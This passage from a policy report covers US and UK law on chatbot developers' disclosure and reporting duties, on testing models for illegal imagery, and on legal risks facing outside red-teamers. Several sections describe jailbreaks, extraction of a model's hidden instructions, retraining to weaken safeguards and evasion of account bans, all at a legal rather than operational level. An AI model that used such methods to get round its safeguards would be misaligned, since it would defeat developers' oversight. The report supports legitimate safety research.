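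The emergency exception also works poorly in foreign cases. The Act defines a governmental entity as an American federal, state or local body, which leaves out the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. On a strict reading, a developer that learns of an imminent attack in Canada should send the conversation to an American agency such as the FBI, which can pass it on. That may take only a phone call, but it is an odd extra step when a school is in danger, and an amendment could remove it.

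Another exception lets a provider disclose contents when necessary to protect its own rights or property. It doesn't limit who can receive them, so it can cover a warning to another company. Like the Wiretap Act's similar exception, it fits poorly when a user threatens strangers rather than the provider. A further exception lets a provider give the police evidence of a crime that it came across inadvertently. A developer that runs classifiers to find such evidence would struggle to show that it found the evidence inadvertently. Users can also consent to disclosure, though courts may not accept a vague sentence in the terms of service as consent.

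The rules for account records are looser. A Lawfare article divides data other than contents into six types of user-identifying information, including names, payment details and network addresses, and a remaining category often called metadata. A provider needs an emergency or another exception to volunteer any of these records to an American government body, but it may give them to anyone else. A developer can therefore send a suspicious user's name to a competitor more easily than to the local police. It can also give account records directly to the Canadian police, who fall outside the Act's definition of government.

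### Does the Act cover chatbots?

Congress wrote the Act with email and rented computer storage in mind, and lawyers disagree over whether it covers chatbots. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that it does. She notes that courts have treated the exchange between a browser and a website as an electronic communication for more than 20 years, even though the other end is a computer. Courts have also counted search queries as the contents of communications. A Homeland Security agent cited the Act when applying for a warrant to search OpenAI's records, though Pfefferkorn concedes that he may have copied the wording from a template. Lawyers on a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that the Act probably covers many chatbots, but acknowledged that a court could decide otherwise because the Act's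 definitions are outdated.

The main argument against coverage is that companies use the data for their own purposes. The ban on disclosure by remote computing services protects contents only if the provider lacks authority to use them for anything beyond storage and processing. In 2024, California's Court of Appeal held that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act because they could access and use customers' information for their own business. A developer that trains models on users' chats looks similar. EFF, a digital-rights group, urged the California Supreme Court to overturn the ruling, arguing that users still expect a provider to keep their messages private even if it can read them.

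OpenAI relied on the Act when it tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats sealed. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge ruled that the company had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The judge ordered the release of most of the material on 8 December. Because OpenAI had the burden of justifying secrecy, the ruling leaves open whether the Act applies, and another judge could decide differently after fuller argument.

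A developer could also accept that the Act applies but argue that the developer is the intended recipient of whatever a user types to its chatbot. The Act lets an intended recipient consent to disclosure, so the developer could itself consent. Courts would probably resist this argument because it would let the developer share nearly anything.

If chatbots fall outside the Act, developers would be freer to warn people, but users would lose the Act's requirement that police get a warrant for their conversations. Users would have to rely on the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, and courts have not settled how it applies to chatbots. A clearer statute could keep the warrant requirement and widen the exceptions that let developers warn people. Pell, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, has proposed an update with a modern definition of "processing services".

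### Warning a rival about a banned account

Suppose a developer bans a user who spent a week seeking help with a nerve agent, and expects the user to try a competitor next. The table shows what the developer could send that competitor, assuming the Act applies.

| Information | Status under the Act | Ground for sharing it with a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Account indicators, such as a name, email address or payment card | Account record | The Act permits disclosure to private parties |
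| Network addresses and login times | Account record | The Act permits disclosure to private parties |
| Hashed prompts | Unsettled, but possibly contents | Consent, or protecting the developer's own rights or property |
| Full prompts | Contents | Consent, or protecting the developer's own rights or property |

The table omits the emergency exception because it covers disclosure only to governmental entities, and a rival is not one. Protecting the developer's own rights or property would justify sharing the prompts if the user had attacked its systems, but it is a weak ground in the nerve-agent case, because the danger is to the public and the developer has already closed the account.

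A hash is a short code that software computes from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same code, and a long, unusual text is hard to recover from its code. But the Act defines contents to include any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a message, and if the rival already has the same prompt in its logs, a matching hash reveals exactly what the banned user typed. Ordinary hashes are also of limited use because changing one word produces a completely different code. Software that matches paraphrases would work better but would reveal more of the meaning.

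Even the label "chemical weapons" arguably reveals the substance of what the user wrote. The legally safest warning would therefore list the account indicators and say only that the developer had banned the account. The rival could then check its own logs for the same person, but a careful attacker will change email addresses and payment cards. The rival also should not ban anyone on a network match alone, because many innocent people at a university may share one network address.

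The developer must also keep the promises in its privacy policy, and antitrust law may limit how rival developers arrange to share information about users. If the user was attacking computer systems, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may permit broader sharing.

In the European Union, the GDPR covers both account records and messages. One of its recitals treats reporting a possible crime to the authorities as a legitimate interest, and a developer may also process data to protect someone's life. Sharing a user's data with a rival developer is harder to justify, because both companies need a legal basis and an accusation may count as data about offences, which the GDPR restricts. These rules still apply to a hashed email address if the rival can match it to one of its customers. The United Kingdom's exemption for preventing crime could make such sharing easier.

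### The duty to report child abuse material

US law requires a provider that obtains actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it as soon as reasonably possible. Reports go to the CyberTipline, a national clearing house run by the non-profit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes them on to police forces in the US and abroad. An exception in the Stored Communications Act lets the provider include the contents of communications in its report. A very large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 for the first failure and up to $1 million for each later one.

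The reporting duty applies to electronic communication services and remote computing services, the same two categories that the Stored Communications Act uses. If a court ruled that a chatbot is neither, that could weaken both the reporting duty and the Act's ban on disclosure.

The statute expressly does not require providers to search for this material, largely because of the Fourth Amendment. It generally requires the government to get a warrant before searching private messages, but does not restrict a company that searches on its own initiative. But a company that searches on government orders can become the government's agent. In 1989 the Supreme Court treated drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules as government searches. If Congress ordered developers to scan every chat, defendants could argue that each scan was a warrantless search, and courts might exclude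 the evidence.

Appeals courts have accepted evidence from voluntary scanning partly because the companies chose to scan. But police still need a warrant to search further than the company did. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that police needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google's software had matched to known abuse images, because no Google employee had looked at the attachments.

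### Should the law require more reports?

The Tumbler Ridge shooting is the best argument for a duty to report threats of violence. OpenAI had found a worrying account, had at least some legal room to act, and had employees who wanted to tell the police, but it relied on its own reporting threshold, which it has since abandoned. Helen Hayes of McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, quoted in Freezenet's *Canadian Government Considers Expanding Online Harms Bill to Include AI*, wants a "defined regulatory framework" setting out what staff should do next. A common standard would also stop a company from gaining privacy-minded customers by reporting less than its rivals. But nobody knows whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting eight months later.

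Threats are much harder to recognise than abuse images, because a reviewer can usually see that an image is illegal but has to guess whether someone who writes about shootings will carry one out. Suppose a chatbot has 800 million users and 80 of them are planning a serious attack. A classifier that catches 90% of the attackers and flags one innocent user in 10,000 would flag 72 attackers and about 80,000 innocent people. If human reviewers cleared 99% of those innocent people and reported 90% of the flagged attackers, the police would still receive about 800 false reports and 65 true ones.

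A mistaken report can do lasting damage. In 2021 Google reported a San Francisco father who had photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account. A report about a violent threat could send armed officers to someone in a mental-health crisis. Fines for failing to report would make mistaken reports more likely, because a company would have reason to report every doubtful case.

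People who fear a report may also stop asking for help. Many American states require therapists to act when a patient threatens someone, and the economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that mandatory duties to warn increased homicides by about 5%. This may be because patients said less or therapists avoided dangerous patients. It is only one estimate, and it concerns therapists rather than chatbots, but it is a reason not to assume that more reporting always saves lives.

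The surveillance objection is strongest against a duty to search. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy argues that mandatory reporting would require companies to monitor and disclose private conversations on a scale that "sits uneasily" with Canada's constitutional rights. It also considers reporting a last resort that does not address how companies design their chatbots. Geist (2026) opposed using Canada's earlier online-harms bill for private chats in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*.

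A narrower change would meet much of this criticism. Legislators could confirm that the emergency exception applies to chatbots, let developers send urgent reports to trusted foreign police, and allow a short severity label in warnings to rival developers. They could limit any reporting duty to threats that a human reviewer has judged credible and serious, and protect companies that make honest mistakes, whether by reporting a harmless user or by failing to report a dangerous one. Developers would still have a reason to employ fewer reviewers, since they would have to report only the threats their reviewers found.

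## When is testing a model itself a crime?

American developers generally have to report child sexual abuse material they find on their services, but they may commit a crime by testing whether their own models will produce it. If the model does, the tester has made an illegal image and probably stored it. Neither British nor American law has a general exception for research. In 2026 the UK gave ministers the power to authorise testers, while US federal law offers a defence that covers no more than two images.

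### Why a good motive may not help

The UK's Protection of Children Act 1978 bans making an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child. A pseudo-photograph is an image that looks like a photograph, however it was made, and the child need not exist. British courts have long treated downloading an image as making it, so a tester could hardly argue that the model made the image and the tester only asked for it. Other statutes ban possessing these images or similar drawings.

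*Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests frontier models, slightly overstates the law when it calls creating or possessing such material "illegal in all contexts". The 1978 Act already has a defence for someone who needed to make an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and a person with a "legitimate reason" may possess one. But a developer checking a product before launch is not investigating any particular crime, and it would learn whether a court accepted its defence only when one of its employees stood trial. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, was more accurate when he wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that companies "are legally blocked, or face significant legal risk".

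Testers may be committing a crime even when the model refuses, because both countries also punish attempts. A useful test takes many requests. If a model produces an illegal image once in every 500 requests, testers would need about 1,500 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and another 1,500 after each repair to check that it worked. Each illegal image could be another offence.

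### The British testing defence

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers create defences, by regulation, for people they have authorised to test technology. An authorised tester could investigate whether somebody built or adapted a tool to produce prohibited material, or whether an ordinary tool can produce it. The second test covers a general-purpose image model whose developer never intended it for abuse.

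The government's first version of the power covered only child abuse images. Hanson's November 2025 amendments extended it to extreme pornography and to intimate images of adults made or shared without their consent. The final list of offences also includes possessing written advice on abusing children, so testers could examine a chatbot's text as well as an image model's pictures. The list omits some offences that the same Act creates, such as possessing pornography that depicts sex between relatives, though anyone with a legitimate reason to possess those images has a separate defence. Ministers can add offences to the list.

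Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees to recover their costs. They can also make breaking a condition a crime punishable by a fine. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* justifies the offence on the grounds that an authorised tester might seriously neglect the safety conditions. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations but not individual authorisations, which the Home Office regards as administrative.

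AISI expects the government to authorise a "small number" of organisations, including developers and charities. AISI is working with the Home Office to consult experts on the safeguards. According to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025), the expert group's tasks include protecting sensitive data, preventing leaks of illegal images and supporting researchers distressed by the work.

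The power exists, but there was no public sign by early December 2026 that ministers had used it.

| Part of the regime | Function | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sections 111 and 112 | Let ministers create the defence and list the offences it can cover | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| Regulations under section 111 | Would contain the defence itself and the rules for authorising testers | None found |
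| Authorised testers | Could rely on the defence | None found |
| Section 72 | Bans abuse-image generators in England and Wales | Not in force in late August 2026, with no start date |
| Section 248 | Lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to AI services | In force since Parliament passed the Act |

Until the regulations exist, a British tester has only the older defences to rely on.

### Tools built for abuse

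Section 72 targets offenders who take an off-the-shelf model and train it further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. It would ban making, possessing or supplying anything "made or adapted" for creating abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Equivalent offences would apply in Scotland and Northern Ireland. In a factsheet on the Act, the UK Government (2026) says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The wording mostly supports this, since developers make general-purpose models for other uses.

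Researchers who study offenders' tools have more reason to worry, because they must possess a generator to examine it. Section 72 has defences for the intelligence agencies, for the communications regulator Ofcom, and for anyone who can prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A child-protection charity could probably use the last of these, but only after being charged, whereas authorisation under the testing defence would come before the work started. If ministers bring the generator offence into force before they make the testing regulations, researchers who hold these models for study will risk prosecution under the new offence before they can get that authorisation.

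### Permission or duty?

Hanson told the House of Lords that testers who created illegal images "could be liable to prosecution" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). He argued that testing would let developers find weaknesses in their models and design out harmful outputs. The IWF, a charity whose analysts find and remove abuse material online, welcomed the proposal to authorise testing (IWF, 2025). The government's press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, named the IWF as a possible authorised tester.

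IWF also supplied the figures behind the announcement: it recorded 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material from January to October 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. These figures show a growing problem, but they count only what IWF dealt with, not everything in circulation. They also don't show how many of the images came from models that developers could have fixed by testing. Where offenders have retrained a downloaded model on abuse images, testing it before release might have made little difference.

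The Grok scandal is better evidence for testing. According to speeches in Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), users of xAI's chatbot created and shared sexualised images of real people early in 2026, and some of the harmful content involved children. Grok was a mainstream product that xAI controlled and could have changed before release.

Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the Lords who campaigns for children's online safety, objected that the defence gave companies "permission, not obligation". A company that would rather not know what its model can do may never apply. In November 2025 she proposed a duty on online services, including AI models, to assess the risk that people would use them to create abuse images. A service outside the Online Safety Act that failed to reduce the risk could have faced a penalty of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever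 was greater, according to Parallel Parliament. A later version, Amendment 209, required services covered by that Act to report any risk to Ofcom within two working days.

Hanson replied that the amendment would duplicate the Online Safety Act and create legal uncertainty. The Conservative opposition supported the aim but asked what standard the assessments would have to meet, and what would happen to a company that did one badly. On 2 March 2026 the Lords rejected the amendment by 145 votes to 121, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026).

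Kidron's duty and the government's defence would work better together. Without the defence, a developer can assess some risks on paper, but it can't measure how often its safeguards fail without running tests that may be illegal. If there is a defence but no duty, careless companies may not test, even though careful ones will.

Ministers could still impose a duty through the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which lets them extend the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content, including risk assessment, to AI services. They must report their progress to Parliament by 31 December 2026 unless they have already presented draft regulations.

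### American law

US federal law bans producing, distributing and possessing child pornography. The definition includes computer-generated images that an ordinary viewer could not distinguish from pictures of a real child, and images altered to show an identifiable child. A separate obscenity statute covers drawings and wholly artificial images, and does not require prosecutors to prove that the child exists. Neither law has a general exception for research or safety testing.

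Congress created a narrow affirmative defence for someone who possessed fewer than three images. The person must promptly and in good faith destroy the images or report them to law enforcement, and must not let anyone except law enforcement see them in the meantime. The defence suits an office worker who opens the wrong email attachment, but it suits a tester badly because it covers possession and not production, and a tester has deliberately tried to produce the image. A tester would also lose the defence by possessing a third image, and could not show any image to the colleague who has to repair the model.

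Defendants charged under the child-pornography statute can also argue that no real child was used to produce the image, unless it shows an identifiable child. This is hard for a tester to prove. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that a large public dataset used to train image models contained abuse images, and outside experts confirmed more than a thousand of them. Courts have not settled whether a model trained on pictures of real children "uses" those children each time it generates a new image.

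The Constitution protects some private possession, but too little to help a developer. In October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Anderegg* that the First Amendment protects a person who keeps AI-generated abuse images at home, if the images show no real person and never leave the house. Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, calls the ruling "narrow by design" and notes that its author, Judge John Lee, invited the Supreme Court to revisit the precedents behind it. A developer can't rely on the ruling because it tests on its own or rented servers, shares results among staff, and can't be certain that a generated face does not belong to a real child.

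### Calls for an American safe harbour

Most of the American scholarship on testing models for AI-generated child sexual abuse material comes from Stanford. Stanford research recommended that Congress create a safe harbour for developers who do this testing, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Stanford scholar Riana Pfefferkorn made the case again in the New York Times after the Grok scandal. She wrote that the law does not properly distinguish honest testers from malicious users, which "frightens companies" away from rigorous testing, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*.

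Newser reports that Pfefferkorn compared the problem to computer security, where the Justice Department adopted a policy in 2022 to protect good-faith researchers. A similar policy on model testing could come sooner than a statute, but it would not bind state prosecutors, and most states have their own laws against AI-generated abuse images. Congress could solve that problem with a safe harbour that overrides state law.

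The PROACTIV AI Data Act, a 2025 bill from Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim, would encourage developers to screen their training data for known abuse images and give those who do some protection from liability. It would not clearly protect a tester who makes a new image.

Any safe harbour carries risks. An offender could claim to be a tester, and a company's collection of test results could leak. If a generated image resembles a real child, making it can wrong that child even if the image never leaves the laboratory. The British approach reduces these risks by requiring testers to get permission first and follow conditions on how they work. However, academics and small developers, who also release image models, may not get permission.

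British authorisation would probably not protect an American company either. If a charity in Cambridge sends a request to a model running in Virginia, the resulting image may exist on a server there, where US federal law applies. The company could avoid this by installing a copy of the model in the UK for the test, but it would have to send its most valuable software abroad.

### What developers do instead

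AISI reports that most companies have relied on "indirect and imperfect methods". This is fairly strong evidence of obstruction, though it would be stronger if AISI had named the companies or described a test one of them had cancelled. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, likewise describes "important legal and ethical limits" on what testers can generate directly in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*.

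One indirect method is testing by proxy, in which a developer measures something lawful and infers how the model would behave in the illegal case. For example, it can check how reliably its filters block sexual images of adults. If they block 9,990 of 10,000 requests, their failure rate for that material is about 1 in 1,000. But the proxy can't show whether the failure rate for child abuse images is lower, because developers put more effort into preventing them, or higher, because determined offenders put more effort into getting round the safeguards.

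Developers also filter their training data by comparing each image's hash with the hashes of child abuse images that police and charities have identified. This removes the known images and spares the children in them from having those pictures used again. But it misses images that nobody has catalogued, and a clean dataset does not prove that a model is safe, because image models routinely produce scenes that were not in their training data.

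Checking a model's output against the same hashes is less useful because nearly everything an image model generates is new. The UK Government acknowledges a similar limit in border scans, which use its own database of millions of files but cannot detect new material. Developers can add classifiers designed to recognise abuse in unfamiliar images, but they then need a lawful way to measure how often those classifiers are wrong.

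A developer that avoids the direct test still faces legal risk. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) warns that developers, researchers and company representatives may face criminal liability for providing a model that others use to make abuse images, but argues that they can reduce the risk. Testing could be one way to do so if the law allowed it. However, if a company found a serious weakness through testing and released the model anyway, a prosecutor could use the company's knowledge of the weakness against it.

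## Can outside researchers be sued for testing a model?

A developer can sue an outside researcher who breaks its rules while testing its model, most easily for breach of contract. Two American statutes, one on hacking and one on copyright, add a smaller risk, which courts and agencies have reduced since 2021. Most of the reprisals that researchers have documented are account suspensions, which can end a project without a lawsuit.

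The people at risk are academics, journalists and hobbyists who have no agreement with the developer beyond an ordinary account. A developer's own staff and hired testers have its permission, though that permission doesn't protect them if the output itself is illegal, as with sexual images of children.

### Terms that forbid probing

Anyone who opens an account with a commercial model accepts its terms of service, which usually list forbidden requests. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) found that the leading companies' terms prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. A researcher who asks a chatbot for self-harm instructions to see whether it refuses breaks the same rule as a user who wants the instructions.

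A developer suing for breach of contract would have to prove a financial loss to recover more than a token sum, and that loss may be only a few hundred dollars of computing. It can suspend the researcher's account more quickly and without going to court. Reid Southen, who studied whether the image generator Midjourney copied protected works, lost his access after he first reported his results. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too and kept his subscription fees. It also added a warning to its terms that users who tried to violate intellectual property rights could face legal action.

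Suspensions have also changed what researchers test. Masterkey, a study of automated jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards), left the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot out of its main experiment, partly because the chatbot worked best in Chinese and partly because repeated failed attempts led to suspension. Researchers can avoid suspension by downloading an open model and testing it on their own computers. Longpre and other academics argued that this is why independent evaluation concentrates on Meta's open models. This is good evidence of obstruction, but the obstacle is the company's control of its service, which a change to a statute would not necessarily remove.

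### What counts as hacking?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes anyone who intentionally "accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and obtains information by doing so. It covers every computer connected to the internet. Penalties run from a fine to ten years in prison, and a company that suffers damage or loss can sue. Some courts used to read the Act so broadly that using a computer for a forbidden purpose could be a crime.

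The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money. He used his own valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The court held that he had not violated the Act, which covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not people with bad motives for obtaining information they already have access to. It called this test "gates-up-or-down".

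An ordinary jailbreak looks fairly safe under this test because the researcher has an account, the developer's system accepts the prompt, and the model answers. A prompt that extracts another customer's files is much riskier because those files are off limits to the researcher. Extracting the developer's hidden instructions to the model falls between the two.

In a footnote, the court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies can too. Schneier on Security's *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA* (2021) calls this footnote "the confusing part". *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, published by the American Constitution Society, acknowledges that the legal effect of terms of service and cease-and-desist letters remains uncertain, but predicts that courts will read the gate metaphor narrowly.

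A researcher who keeps testing a model after being banned takes a bigger risk. *Van Buren* does not protect former employees who log in to their old employer's systems, because the employer has revoked their access. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that a company had violated the Act by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop. A developer could make the same argument against someone like Southen, who opened new accounts after a ban.

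Prosecution is unlikely in any of these cases if the researcher is honest. In 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research (*Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*). Under the policy, breaking a restriction in terms of service is not enough by itself for charges, and prosecutors must consult the department's computer-crime specialists before charging anyone under the Act. The policy does not protect someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner. It also has no effect on civil suits, as JD Supra points out, or on charges under state law.

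### Why AI research fits the security rules badly

The Justice Department's policy protects people who test for, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability". That describes a tester who discovers that a chatbot leaks other users' conversations, but much AI safety research looks for other kinds of problems. To test for bias, a researcher might send a model 5,000 pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. If the model prefers one set of names, nobody has broken into anything, and a security engineer might not consider that a vulnerability. Someone studying misuse might check whether a model gives a novice useful help with a pathogen. A model can give that help while working exactly as its developer built it. Jailbreaks are closer to security research because they defeat a safeguard, but they don't usually expose anyone's data.

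The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that existing protections may miss tests for discrimination, inaccuracy or toxic output. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting flaws, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the Justice Department's policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI, but decided to write its own terms in the meantime.

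Security rules also tend to be written for flaws that a single demonstration can prove. Under Anthropic's disclosure policy, as quoted by CyberScoop, researchers should do only what is "minimally required" to show that a vulnerability exists. A login page that accepts a wrong password once has a bug, but one successful jailbreak shows much less, because measuring how often it works takes many attempts, as with tests for illegal images. Anthropic also asks researchers to coordinate the timing of publication with it. That is normal in computer security, but some jailbreaks work on several developers' models, so a researcher may need to warn all of them.

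### The exemption that the Copyright Office refused

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed in 1998, bans people from bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Software is a copyrighted work, so the ban can apply to research on it. Every three years the US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions, and one already covers good-faith security research.

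In the round that ended in October 2024, a petitioner asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI. Supporters, including academics and an industry group called the Hacking Policy Council, wanted to widen it to all "trustworthiness" research. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Office about the value of such research. Opponents included the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, which feared the exemption would cover any disc player with AI in it.

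The Office recommended refusal, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted its recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). The refusal was partly good news for researchers, because the main reason for it was that section 1201 probably did not forbid their work. The table sets out the reasoning in the Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) and the remaining risks.

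| Technique | The Office's view | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a new account after a ban | Using valid login details does not bypass the login system | Breach of contract, another ban, possibly the computer-fraud act |
| Spacing out requests, or changing network addresses, to deal with a rate limit | A rate limit does not control access to a work in the sense the law requires | Breach of contract, another ban |
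| Jailbreak prompts | The system processes them like any other prompt | Breach of contract, and the computer-fraud act if they expose restricted data |
| Retraining a model to weaken its safeguards | Safety training is unlikely to count as an access control | Breach of contract |
| Breaking into the login system | Could violate section 1201 | Section 1201 and the computer-fraud act |

The Office also found no evidence that section 1201 had stopped anyone's research. Supporters cited the Masterkey study and Southen's bans, but neither showed a researcher giving up because of the law. The Masterkey team had tested OpenAI's, Microsoft's and Google's chatbots without reporting any trouble. The Office added that a needless exemption could do harm by implying that similar research outside its terms was illegal.

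The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, agreed with the Office about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about some jailbreaks. In its view, a prompt that makes a model reveal its hidden instructions bypasses an access control. It also gave more weight to researchers' statements that the law discouraged them. The Office replied that these statements were vague and gave no examples. On this record, the Office had the better argument about what was stopping researchers, but the disagreement shows that a court could reject the Office's view of some jailbreaks.

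A researcher threatened under section 1201 can now cite the Copyright Office's analysis, but the analysis is not an exemption. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that the law probably still bans breaking encryption for AI research that has no security purpose. Suzy Wilson, the Office's general counsel, said the decision was not a judgment on the research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Office suggested that Congress might want to act.

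For the next round of exemptions, the U.S. Copyright Office announced in October 2026 that it intended to renew every existing exemption except one on repairing medical devices, which it will review from scratch. It also sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* requires supporters to submit their evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027, with replies due a month later. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. Petitions closed in August, so anyone who missed that date will have to wait for the following round. Supporters of an AI exemption would do best to cite a named project that someone dropped on legal advice about section 1201, since the 2024 record had none.

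### Two kinds of safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue over good-faith research that followed its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend researchers' accounts for such work. They wanted both because a researcher protected from lawsuits can still lose the account the research depends on.

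Their evidence of a chilling effect comes largely from informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues. They describe researchers who wait to see whether others get into trouble before starting similar work, who study harmless-looking text attacks instead of more disturbing images, or who show their findings only to close contacts. These reports are plausible, but they come from people asking for protection and don't show how common the behaviour is. The account suspensions are firmer evidence. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) made the case for protection to policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, arguing that companies implicitly threaten to ban people who demonstrate flaws.

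*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a shared system for passing reports to every developer whose model may have the same flaw. It also proposed disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs and protect the people who submit reports.

Industry has adopted part of this. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) published a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action, to exempt researchers from some restrictive terms, and to support them if someone else makes a claim over authorised research. The promise covers only AI systems the company owns or controls. HackerOne named no adopters when it announced the terms. It lists Anthropic as a customer, but customers don't have to adopt the terms.

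| Protection | From a lawsuit by the developer? | From account suspension? |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy of 2022 | No, only from federal charges | No |
| Legal safe harbour proposed by Longpre and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Technical safe harbour proposed by Longpre and colleagues | No | Yes |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbour | Yes, if the developer adopts it | No explicit promise, though exemptions from some terms may help |

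In March 2026, OpenAI widened the range of reports it accepts from outsiders by opening a public Safety Bug Bounty, which covers abuse and safety risks even when they are not security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). These include attacks that trick an AI agent into leaking data, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A company is unlikely to sue someone for sending a report it asked for, but a list of accepted problems gives researchers less freedom than permission to study whatever seems important.

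For more dangerous subjects, OpenAI chooses the testers. Its biology bounty has offered up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many questions, but only accepted applicants can take part. It also runs a network of vetted red-teamers, some of whom work as little as five to ten hours a year, and decides which of them to hire for each project. These programmes give useful access to the people admitted but don't help a critic whom the company turns down. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees improves the chances of getting in.

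### Statutory protection in Europe

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime and has no defence for good-faith research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, provided they meet certain safeguards.

Portugal enacted a defence that month as part of its new cybersecurity law. Researchers escape punishment if they act only to find vulnerabilities and improve security, promptly report what they find, and seek no profit beyond their normal pay. They may not use phishing, install malware or take a service offline. Germany's justice ministry had published a draft with a similar aim in November 2024.

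These provisions are worded in terms of computer security, so they have the same weakness as the American policy. A Portuguese researcher who finds a way into a chatbot's database has a clear defence, but one who measures how often the chatbot encourages an eating disorder may not. The second researcher is less likely to need a defence, because an ordinary conversation with a chatbot hardly looks like a break-in. Neither law would stop the developer from closing either researcher's account.

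### How developers can tell researchers from attackers

Developers object that attackers can pose as researchers. Someone testing whether a model will help make a nerve agent sends the same prompts as someone who wants the nerve agent. An exemption for every user who claimed to be a researcher would also cover attackers who made that claim.

This objection is much stronger against the technical safe harbour than the legal one, because a developer that promises not to suspend accounts gives up its quickest way to stop an attack. Under a promise not to sue, it can still suspend an account when its monitors raise an alarm, and it can still sue anyone who acted in bad faith. The Copyright Office raised a related concern about an exemption covering servers that researchers had no legal right to access, saying it would have to consider abuse and the companies' computing costs, which might affect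 the free services they offer the public.

Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to limit the danger. A developer could let trusted universities or non-profit groups decide who gets a protected account, or it could suspend accounts as usual but explain why and give researchers a proper appeal. The appeal seems easier to start with, because the developer could still suspend accounts immediately, and a researcher who had written down the test plan beforehand could use it to get the account back. But an appeal that takes two months would ruin many student projects, so the developer would need to set a deadline for answering.

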